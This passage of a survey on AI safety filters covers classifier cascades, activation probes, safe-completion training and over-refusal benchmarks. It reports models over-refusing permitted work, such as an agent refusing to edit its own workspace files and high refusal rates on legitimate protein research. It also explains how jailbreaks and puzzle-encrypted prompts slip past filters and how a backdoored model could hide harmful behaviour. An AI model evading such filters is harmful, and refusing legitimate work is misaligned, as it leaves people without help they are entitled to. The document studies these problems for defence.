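The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. In a paid red-teaming programme, testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it and found no universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which no public service could tolerate. The researchers tested the version with the 0.38% increase only against automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak,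 so the two accounts either disagree or describe different programmes.

The classifiers affected some users more than others, much as in the biology example. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry collected by Sharma and colleagues, the model itself declined 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of much harder graduate-level questions. A research chemist might therefore lose a quarter of their questions to a filter that a student would hardly notice. The researchers attributed these errors to the classifiers' limited ability to handle advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers did make fewer of them at the same level of robustness.

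### Reading the whole exchange, in stages

The first generation of classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that prompted it. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the old pair.

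To reduce compute, the researchers arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges without annoying users, because its flags only trigger a second check. If it uses a third as much compute as the large one, the cascade uses $1/3 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ times as much as running the large one on everything. The actual saving was larger because the researchers had also moved to newer, more efficient models: the exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the new system.

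Most of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, which had to read every exchange from scratch. A probe avoids this by reusing the activations that the main model has already computed. At each token $t$, it multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, $W$ holds one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum $z_t$ into an estimated probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion weights, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

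A single odd token can produce a high score, and one such spike would be enough to block an answer. In training, the probe therefore averages over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The researchers averaged $z$ over $M = 16$ tokens. Suppose one token gives $z = 8$ and the 15 before it each give $-4$. That token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is $(8 - 60)/16 = -3.25$, which gives a probability under 4%. If all 16 tokens gave $z = 2$, the probability would be 88%. In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

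The training labels cause another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may open just like a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single alarm ends the answer.

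Google DeepMind has also deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones, where averaging scores over the whole text can dilute a brief harmful passage. They got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. Like raising the threshold, averaging over more text reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a short harmful passage.

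Their cascade, unlike Anthropic's, has two thresholds. The probe passes cases with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends only the ones in between to a full language model. When it sent about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. Cyber requests are especially hard to sort because attackers and defenders ask for very similar things. Security professionals are therefore the most exposed to false positives, and the researchers gave these errors extra weight when they set the threshold. They also report that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the filter.

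### What the production system achieved

Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate exchange classifier. For those, it combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the two scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a filter scores real exchanges without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

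| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest improvement is that it uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that using it to guard Claude Opus 4 would increase compute by roughly 1%.

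The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from the original 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%. But when Cunningham's team rebuilt the first generation, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two versions before it. The probe may be part of the reason, since the researchers found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They don't report how often, and they give no refusal rate for biology or chemistry traffic, where the first generation's false positives were concentrated.

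Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two figures are nearly the same if harmful queries are as rare as in the worked example. That rarity is an assumption, and neither document reports how many flags were correct.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack did this for all eight. That is a strong result for a filter that uses so little compute, but one serious weakness is too little data to estimate a rate reliably. At the rebuilt first-generation system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious weaknesses on average,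 but one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The rewards and some of the questions also changed between the two tests.

Another reason for caution is that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper reports no universal jailbreaks for the final system, but it doesn't make clear whether the same experts tried to find any. Cunningham and colleagues published the work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but they all work at Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on private traffic.

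### What happens after a flag

A probe makes detection much finer because it uses activations from every layer and updates its score at every token, with almost no added computation. But the score is used only to decide whether the answer continues or stops. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes the normal dose, then a lethal quantity, then advice on an accidental double dose. A probe might react at the sentence giving the lethal quantity, but the software would still cut off the advice, which the customer needed most.

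A system can replace a flagged answer instead of blocking it. Hu and colleagues kept Azure's filter on the answers and changed only what happened after a flag. A small language model either rewrote the answer or wrote a refusal that addressed the user's question, and the filter checked the new text before the user saw it. Of 120 flagged answers, 117 got a replacement that passed, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. The share of conversations that ended with a safe, relevant answer rose from 85.68% to 95.04%. The share with a harmful answer stayed at 2.40% because the filter had never flagged those answers.

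The gain in usefulness is less impressive than it looks because a well-explained refusal counts as useful, and the system marked 83 of the 120 flagged answers for refusal and only 37 for rewriting. In one case, the filter mistakenly flagged an answer that carefully rebutted a prejudice about Hindus. The user instead got a short refusal that cited policy, which scored just as well.

Rewriting also delays the reply, because the small model took about half a second on average and the filter has to check the complete new text before anyone can read it. More seriously for a pharmacy, reviewers found that some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm left out a crisis line or similar help that the original reply had included.

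## Whether filters outside the model can be enough

Larger classifiers and better training data have made filters more accurate. Ball, Gluch and colleagues, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that better engineering cannot fix all the mistakes that remain. They prove that for some models no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and conclude that filters outside a model cannot ensure its safety. The theorems are narrower than that conclusion, but they identify a real weakness.

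### The gap in computing power

The argument assumes that the filter uses much less compute than the model. This is usually true, because a filter as large as the model would add a lot of cost and delay. The filter's developer may query the model freely but can't see its weights or activations. The filter must also let nearly all harmless prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

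The remaining assumption comes from cryptography. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can open, but only after a known amount of computation. The classic version, from 1996, hides a number $s$:

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers, $r$ is a random number, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Someone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to start with $r$, then square and take the remainder $t$ times in a row. Extra processors don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

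The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose they are 7 and 11, so $n = 77$, and let $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. A solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77, and gets 16. The maker divides the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the same answer from $2^4 = 16$ with two squarings. With very large primes, the maker can quickly create a puzzle that takes everyone else a long time to solve. Nobody has found a shortcut for solvers in decades of use, though it hasn't been proved that none exists.

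An attacker can encrypt a harmful request using $s$ as the key. A model with enough computing time can find the key and read the request, but a much faster filter cannot. The encrypted request would look suspicious as a long string of random digits, so Ball and colleagues hide it in the wording of an ordinary prompt. Software that writes prompts chooses randomly between plausible words, and the encrypted request can replace that randomness. A filter that can't decrypt the request can't distinguish the resulting prompt from a harmless one.

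### What the theorems rule out

The main theorem shows that, for any model $M$ and any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, someone could build a modified model $M'$ that treats almost all of those prompts exactly as $M$ does. When $M'$ receives a specially made prompt with a request hidden in a puzzle, it solves the puzzle and answers the request. No filter that runs much faster than $M'$ can reliably tell these special prompts from the harmless ones. "Much faster" means that if the puzzle takes $t$ steps to solve, the filter takes far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is some fixed number between 0 and 1.

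The attacker and $M'$ don't need to share a secret for this. If they do share one, or if $M'$ publishes an encryption key, the result covers every filter that runs in polynomial time (the usual definition of an efficient program), including filters more powerful than the model.

The theorem on filtering outputs also covers filters that use more computing power than the model, but only for a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can recognise. As an example, Ball and colleagues imagine a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain clients. Their proof uses a more artificial case, in which the harm depends on the contents of a puzzle that no efficient filter can open. They grant that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A lethal quantity written in plain figures is fairly easy to recognise, so the theorem is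 little reason for the pharmacy to stop checking answers.

A filter could also reword each prompt before passing it on, which might destroy a hidden message. For this case, the proof relies on watermarks, which are hidden signals in a text that let a developer show which model wrote it. If a watermark survives a certain range of edits, an attacker can use it as a secret trigger for $M'$. A filter that makes only those edits must either reject the prompt or pass the trigger on. The formal result requires the attacker and the model to share a key, and no known watermark survives every edit. A filter that fully paraphrases each request might therefore remove the trigger. The theorem also covers only prompts, so it doesn't apply to the rewriting of flagged answers that Hu and colleagues tested.

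### From a constructed model to a deployed one

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the results as holding for "any filter-based alignment system". This overstates them, because the theorem proves only that a model like $M'$ can exist, not that any model in use resembles it. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT. The result does not show that attackers can break an honestly trained model, because $M'$ is a new system that someone has to build around $M$. Gluch co-authored the theorem, so this is a clarification, not an independent criticism.

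Ball and colleagues grant that $M'$ may be contrived, but the example still matters to anyone who has to filter a model without seeing inside it. If the pharmacy rents its model from a supplier it doesn't trust, its filter has to work whatever the supplier has built in. Ordinary testing probably won't reveal a hidden mode, since $M'$ behaves normally on almost every harmless prompt. The theorem is strong evidence against relying on a prompt filter that uses little compute when the supplier is untrusted, but it gives much less reason for concern if the supplier is honest.

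The theorem also gives no usable figure for how much computing power a filter needs. Suppose a puzzle takes a trillion steps and a filter uses 1% of that, or 10 billion. The theorem's limit is about a million steps if $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, which the filter far exceeds, but about 63 billion if $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, which it doesn't reach. As puzzles get longer, a filter that uses any fixed percentage of the steps eventually exceeds the limit.

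This weakens a conclusion in the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. The proof shows that a filter with far fewer resources than the model can fail, but not that a filter with equal resources is necessary or would be enough.

Combining filters also helps. Once $M'$ has solved the puzzle, it may answer in plain language, and an output filter can check that answer even though the prompt filter missed the request. To get past both filters, the model would also have to disguise its answer, and the user would have to unlock it. Ball and colleagues point out that a malicious model could do this if the user is willing to use more computing time than the filter.

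The 2025 version answers the charge that its models are contrived with an example from the history of cryptography. Researchers had regarded a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, as a theoretical curiosity before attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The example shows that specialists can dismiss a real danger, but a single case chosen afterwards can't show how often that happens. The Ethereum flaw was also in programs people were already using, whereas someone would have to build $M'$. The peer-reviewed version omits the example and adds experiments.

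A practical attack that followed within months provides better support. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley and his collaborators hid forbidden requests in a simple puzzle that commercial chatbots could solve but their filters could not. The method worked on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Fairoze said it was inspired by cryptography but used none. The computing gap is therefore a practical weakness, but this attack lacks the theorem's guarantee, and a filter with more computing power or suitable training could solve simple puzzles.

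Ball and colleagues found similar results when they ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small filters. Llama Guard missed 34% of them and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts with simple codes, Llama Guard missed 66% to 88%, depending on the code, and ShieldGemma missed 78% to 92%.

The results for undisguised prompts are weak evidence about the theorem. This version of Llama Guard, with 8 billion weights, is larger than two of the three models it guarded, so a smaller size can't explain its misses with those two. The results for disguised prompts fit the theory better, but they measure only how many prompts passed the filter, not how often a model then gave a harmful answer. The paper gives only two examples for a frontier model.

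### Looking inside the model

A prompt filter fails in the theorem because it would have to repeat a large computation that the model performs anyway. A probe can use the result of that computation. After opening the puzzle, $M'$ runs the original model $M$ on the harmful request, and $M$'s activations are then the same as if the user had asked openly. A probe trained on $M$ could react to them with almost no extra computation. The theorem doesn't cover such a probe, because the filters it considers have no access to the model's internals.

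Whoever builds $M'$ could still design its activations to mislead a probe, and the theorem doesn't protect against this. The theorem doesn't rule out filters as powerful as the model, but Marinov and Fitzgerald raise the possibility that inputs designed to fool such a filter could succeed. Kramár and colleagues found that attackers can adapt to a probe even when the developer isn't malicious.

The result also doesn't show that training a model to refuse is safer than filtering it. In Fairoze's attack, the chatbots decoded the harmful requests themselves and answered anyway, so their safety training failed even though they had the information that the filters lacked. The computing gap explains only why the requests reached the models.

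The 2025 version nevertheless draws the philosophical lesson that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. It applies this lesson to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for more autonomous systems. Ball and colleagues object that a guardrail weaker than the system it oversees can't block every harmful prompt. If the guardrail is equally capable, they see no reason to use the untrusted system at all.

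There can be good reasons to use both. A guardrail only has to judge answers, and a system that judges them well may be slow or poor at producing them. Two systems that make different mistakes, such as Anthropic's probe and classifier, can also be safer together than either alone. The theorems concern computing time and access, and a second system could have enough time and access while remaining separate from the model. The lesson about judgment therefore doesn't follow from the proofs, and the peer-reviewed version drops it, along with the original title.

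That version does recommend giving government auditors access to a model's internals, including its weights. This recommendation follows more closely from the mathematics, because the proof describes a model whose hidden behaviour ordinary queries would almost never reveal. The theorems don't establish whether auditors could find that behaviour in the weights.

### Whether more filtering brings harm to zero

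An operator can't use a worst-case theorem to work out how much harm gets past ordinary filters. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to measure this in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They observe that safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible, because the standard sampling formula never gives a token a probability of zero. They call such training "support-preserving" and ask whether a filter with a limited budget can remove the remaining harm.

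Their filters query the model up to 1, 4, 16 or 64 times for each prompt and return one of its answers. The simplest filter chooses the answer with the lowest risk score, based on keywords. Another also considers length and signs of confidence, and a third estimates a typical risk score before accepting an answer below a threshold. The prompts were cybersecurity requests with a harmless framing and unsafe requests from a public collection. The simplest filter generally did best, with these shares of harmful answers:

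| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion weights) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls with more filtering, then levels off above zero at what they call a "harm floor". Harm stayed above zero even with a more elaborate filter that also looked for exploit patterns and had a self-critique step. It also stayed above zero for all five well-known models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in a small test with safety instructions and keyword filtering.

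The improvement clearly slows, but the figures don't establish that it stops. For all three models and all three main filters, the harmful share fell by another 2 or 3 percentage points between 16 and 64 queries. For the largest model with the simplest filter, that removed a quarter of the remaining harm. The researchers don't state how many prompts they used, so it is hard to judge how much of such a small change is due to chance.

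Their theory doesn't predict a fixed floor either. One of their lower bounds on harm is proportional to $d/m$, where $d$ measures how complex the harmful category is and $m$ is the number of queries. This bound is always above zero, but it approaches zero as the number of queries grows.

The remaining harm probably has more to do with these particular filters. Suppose every prompt had a 42% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try, and the filter always recognised a harmless one. After 16 independent tries, the probability that every answer was harmful would be $0.42^{16}$, or about one in a million. The measured rate was 28%, so either some prompts drew answers labelled harmful nearly every time, or the filter often picked a harmful answer when a harmless one was available. These filters had to return one of the model's answers. A filter that could refuse would solve the first problem,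 but it would make the system somewhat less useful.

The measure of harm was crude as well. A program labelled answers using signs such as step-by-step instructions, technical attack terms and refusals, and no human checked its labels. It could easily count a harmless security lesson as harmful or miss a dangerous answer in unusual wording. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as evidence of persistent risk in the settings they tested, not as a definitive lower bound for all safeguards. They report no tests of classifiers like Anthropic's, which are trained on examples, and even the filter they call "white-box" doesn't read activations.

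## Training a model to answer in degrees

Safety training changes which answers a model tends to write, whereas a filter acts on text that a user or a model has already written. Training could therefore teach a model to leave out one dangerous detail and keep everything else, but for years developers mostly used it to teach a choice between answering in full and refusing.

### Refusal training and its two failures

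In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and fully answering harmless ones. The model learns to guess from the prompt whether a request is harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer unsafe.

The researchers, all at OpenAI, illustrate the problem with two requests about igniting a firework material from a distance. Both ask for the same technical values. One reads like an engineering exercise, and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, answered it in full. The other opens with "Tell me how to light", and o3 refused it in one sentence. Since both requests sought the same information, at least one reply was a mistake, unless the difference in wording revealed what the user wanted the information for.

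Some requests are dual-use, meaning that they have legitimate uses but a detailed answer could also help someone do harm. Refusal training handles these requests badly. If the developer draws the line cautiously, the model over-refuses, declining requests it could safely answer, but with a looser line it gives a full answer to anyone who words a risky request innocently. Over-refusal resembles a separate classifier's false positives, but it comes from the model's weights, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

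### Three kinds of answer

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. It applies the safety policy to the model's answer instead of the user's request, so that the model can help as far as the policy allows.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI puts the written policy for the topic before each training prompt and has a reasoning model work out an answer using it. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to apply the rules without seeing them.

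The training examples teach three response modes. A harmless request gets a direct answer. When the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives high-level guidance and leaves out operational detail. If even partial help would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. At the pharmacy, a question about the normal dose would get a direct answer. A question about the danger of an overdose would get the warning signs and the poison line's number, but not the lethal quantity. A customer who announces a plan to poison someone would get a refusal.

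OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version had the model refuse any prompt that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. It should still refuse a user who states a clear wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

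### Why the safe overview wins

The second stage is reinforcement learning, and this is where the method differs most from refusal training. Two reward models each score an answer between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

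$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose someone asks how burglars defeat a common type of door lock, which both a homeowner and a burglar might want to know. With invented scores, four possible answers compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Full step-by-step detail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline answer with some of the steps | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
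| Safe overview of weak points and better locks | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The refusal is completely safe but nearly useless, so its reward is low. Full detail gets no reward, however helpful it is, because its helpfulness score is multiplied by a safety score of zero. The borderline answer is more helpful than the overview, but its safety score halves its reward. Training therefore pushes the model towards the overview. If OpenAI added the two scores instead, full detail would get 1.0 and the refusal 1.1, and a small scoring error could make the most dangerous answer score higher than the refusal.

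Multiplying the scores doesn't enforce a strict limit on safety violations, though. The borderline answer would beat the overview if its safety score were above 0.75, since $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. A fully detailed answer with a minor violation and a safety score of 0.7 would beat it too. The reward lets the model trade a little safety for a lot of helpfulness, so the result depends on how much the safety model lowers the score for small violations. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often it scores them wrongly.

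### What OpenAI measured

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one to refuse and the other to give safe-completions, and kept everything else the same as far as they could. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity, and the rest covered erotic content, hate and sensitive information. A reasoning model labeled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious, and each answer safe or unsafe. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

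In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts may be less impressive than it sounds, because a model can gain a point by refusing more informatively. A bare refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale, and an answer that only teaches the user about safety scores 2.

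In the controlled comparison, safety got slightly worse in one category, malicious prompts about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. They are also unsurprising, because a model that offers partial help has more chances to reveal too much than one that refuses.

The released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, mostly differed more than the controlled pair did. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, and its answers were more helpful for all three kinds of intent. But the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, and the rewritten policy may account for some of the gain, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the training method.

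The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This probably reflects fewer serious mistakes rather than just an increase in minor ones, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall. In the controlled pair, both models were equally safe on the biology prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

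To check the automatic grading, OpenAI had people compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
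| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four grades, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between the released models. These ratings are the strongest evidence in the paper, because the reviewers applied their own standards and the results for both pairs moved in the same direction. But OpenAI designed the method, chose the prompts and ran the tests, and outsiders can't repeat the tests on private conversations.

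Even the opening example has a drawback that the scores don't measure. GPT-5 declined to give any figures in response to the innocently worded fireworks question. It pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist and a calculation template without numbers. That is more useful than a bare refusal, but a professional who got a complete answer from o3 now gets less. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents GPT-5's reply as the better one, but that is true only if the detail was too dangerous to give to an unknown user.

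OpenAI used safe-completions in all its GPT-5 models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the models, credits the method with significant improvements on illicit content in the fast version, which doesn't reason at length. That version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the failures in the second category low in severity. The card doesn't link these declines to safe-completions, and too much else changed between the models to tell whether the method caused them.

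### Do current models still refuse too much?

The first benchmark for over-refusal, XSTest, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, much as a question about killing a frozen computer program might. OR-Bench later extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes both benchmarks as precedents for its own.

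Newer models have little room left to improve their scores on the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from ten public collections and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated.

Developers' own figures are also low. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, with a margin of error larger than the figure. The rate was 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong. Like filters' false positives, these refusals clustered on a few subjects, mostly chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

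RefusalBench focuses on biologists who design proteins, a group whose work touches on sensitive subjects. It contains 47 sets of three prompts that describe the same kind of task but name different targets. One target is an ordinary human protein, another comes from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third is a toxin or comes from a pathogen under the strictest controls. RefusalBench ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models and used three other models to classify the answers. The models' refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

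On the most sensitive targets, nine of 18 frontier models often gave partial help with caveats, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 87.2% of those prompts outright and helped partially with only 6.8%. A company that trains for graded answers may still release a model that rarely gives them where the company considers the risk high enough. But Weidener and colleagues accessed the models through their providers' services, so some refusals may have come from a filter instead of the model. They think filtering explains much of the pattern for Anthropic's models, whose refusals nearly all gave the same reason.

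The paper's main score also rewards refusal. It subtracts a model's refusal rate on the harmless targets from its rate on the most sensitive ones, so a model that refused every sensitive prompt and no harmless one would get the perfect score of 1. Grok 4.20 came closest, with 0.787. But the sensitive prompts describe legitimate research, and a model that gave all of them a careful safe-completion would score zero. The authors work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write as researchers whose own work runs into these refusals.

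Refusals are more disruptive when a model works as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps on its own. A chatbot user can rephrase a question, but one refused step can stop a protein-design pipeline. Refusals can also occur when the subject isn't sensitive. In preliminary runs for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do machine-learning research, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the files in its own workspace as suspicious outside code and refused to edit them. The researchers added a general instruction to the prompt to prevent this.

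Developers have reported better results more recently, with some trade-offs. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models, but that its answers were sometimes too long and detailed in conversations about reducing harm. In September, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but was somewhat more likely than recent models to give an undesirable answer to a single harmful request.

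OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Its main safety measure is now the "safe completion rate", which checks only that the model's response and actions are not disallowed, so a bare refusal would count as a safe completion. OpenAI used a similar measure for GPT-5.6, labelled "not_unsafe". The separate test on legitimate requests is therefore essential, but even together the two tests don't show how much useful content a partial answer keeps.

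### Whether a high-level answer is a safe one

Safe-completion training is based on the assumption that a model can make a risky answer safe by keeping it general. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 models, including GPT-5.4. Each of its 115 sets of prompts has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers for harm and helpfulness.

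The results for the dual-use prompts, averaged across the models, gave little support to that assumption. Graders judged high-level answers that stayed on the requested topic unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). A general account can still reveal which weak point to attack or why a method works. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that were judged unsafe only 19% of the time. For the door lock, this would mean helping the user check and improve their own lock instead of summarising how burglars open it.

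The gap doesn't prove that reframing makes an answer safe, because the type of response wasn't assigned, and the models may have given vague answers mostly to the hardest prompts. Most of the 20 models also came from companies other than OpenAI, so the 58% is not a failure rate for OpenAI's method. GPT-5's reply about fireworks, which offers a checklist, is closer to reframing than to a vague summary.

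GPT-5.4 had the highest score of all the models for answers that were both safe and helpful, 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its average safety was only comparable to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from 2024. When Uppaal and colleagues took prompts that GPT-5.4 had answered unsafely and asked it which kind of response would be appropriate, it often chose a limited answer or a refusal. The model could apply the policy when asked about it, but still included unsafe detail in its answers in ordinary use.

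Wording also still matters. Averaged over the models, only 53% of the dual-use prompts got a safe answer in all five wordings, while 21% got one in none and 25% in some. The usefulness of GPT-5.4's answers to the same request varied widely between wordings, but hardly at all among its safe answers. A small change in phrasing could apparently change its answer from safe to unsafe, which is a milder form of the problem that o3 showed with the fireworks.

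These percentages depend heavily on the grader. On a scale from 0 to 3, its harm ratings for dual-use prompts differed from people's by an average of 0.78, compared with 0.56 between one person's rating and the others'. The human raters were four computer science undergraduates, and the comparison covered answers from only one model. Language models also wrote the prompts, which were single messages rather than real conversations. The ranking of response styles is more believable than the exact rates. The study compares finished models, so unlike OpenAI's controlled pair, it can't isolate the effect of safe-completion training.

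Other researchers have pursued this aim with different methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain why they can't comply and suggest safer alternatives. Its own method changes the model's activations to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Harmless answers that add up

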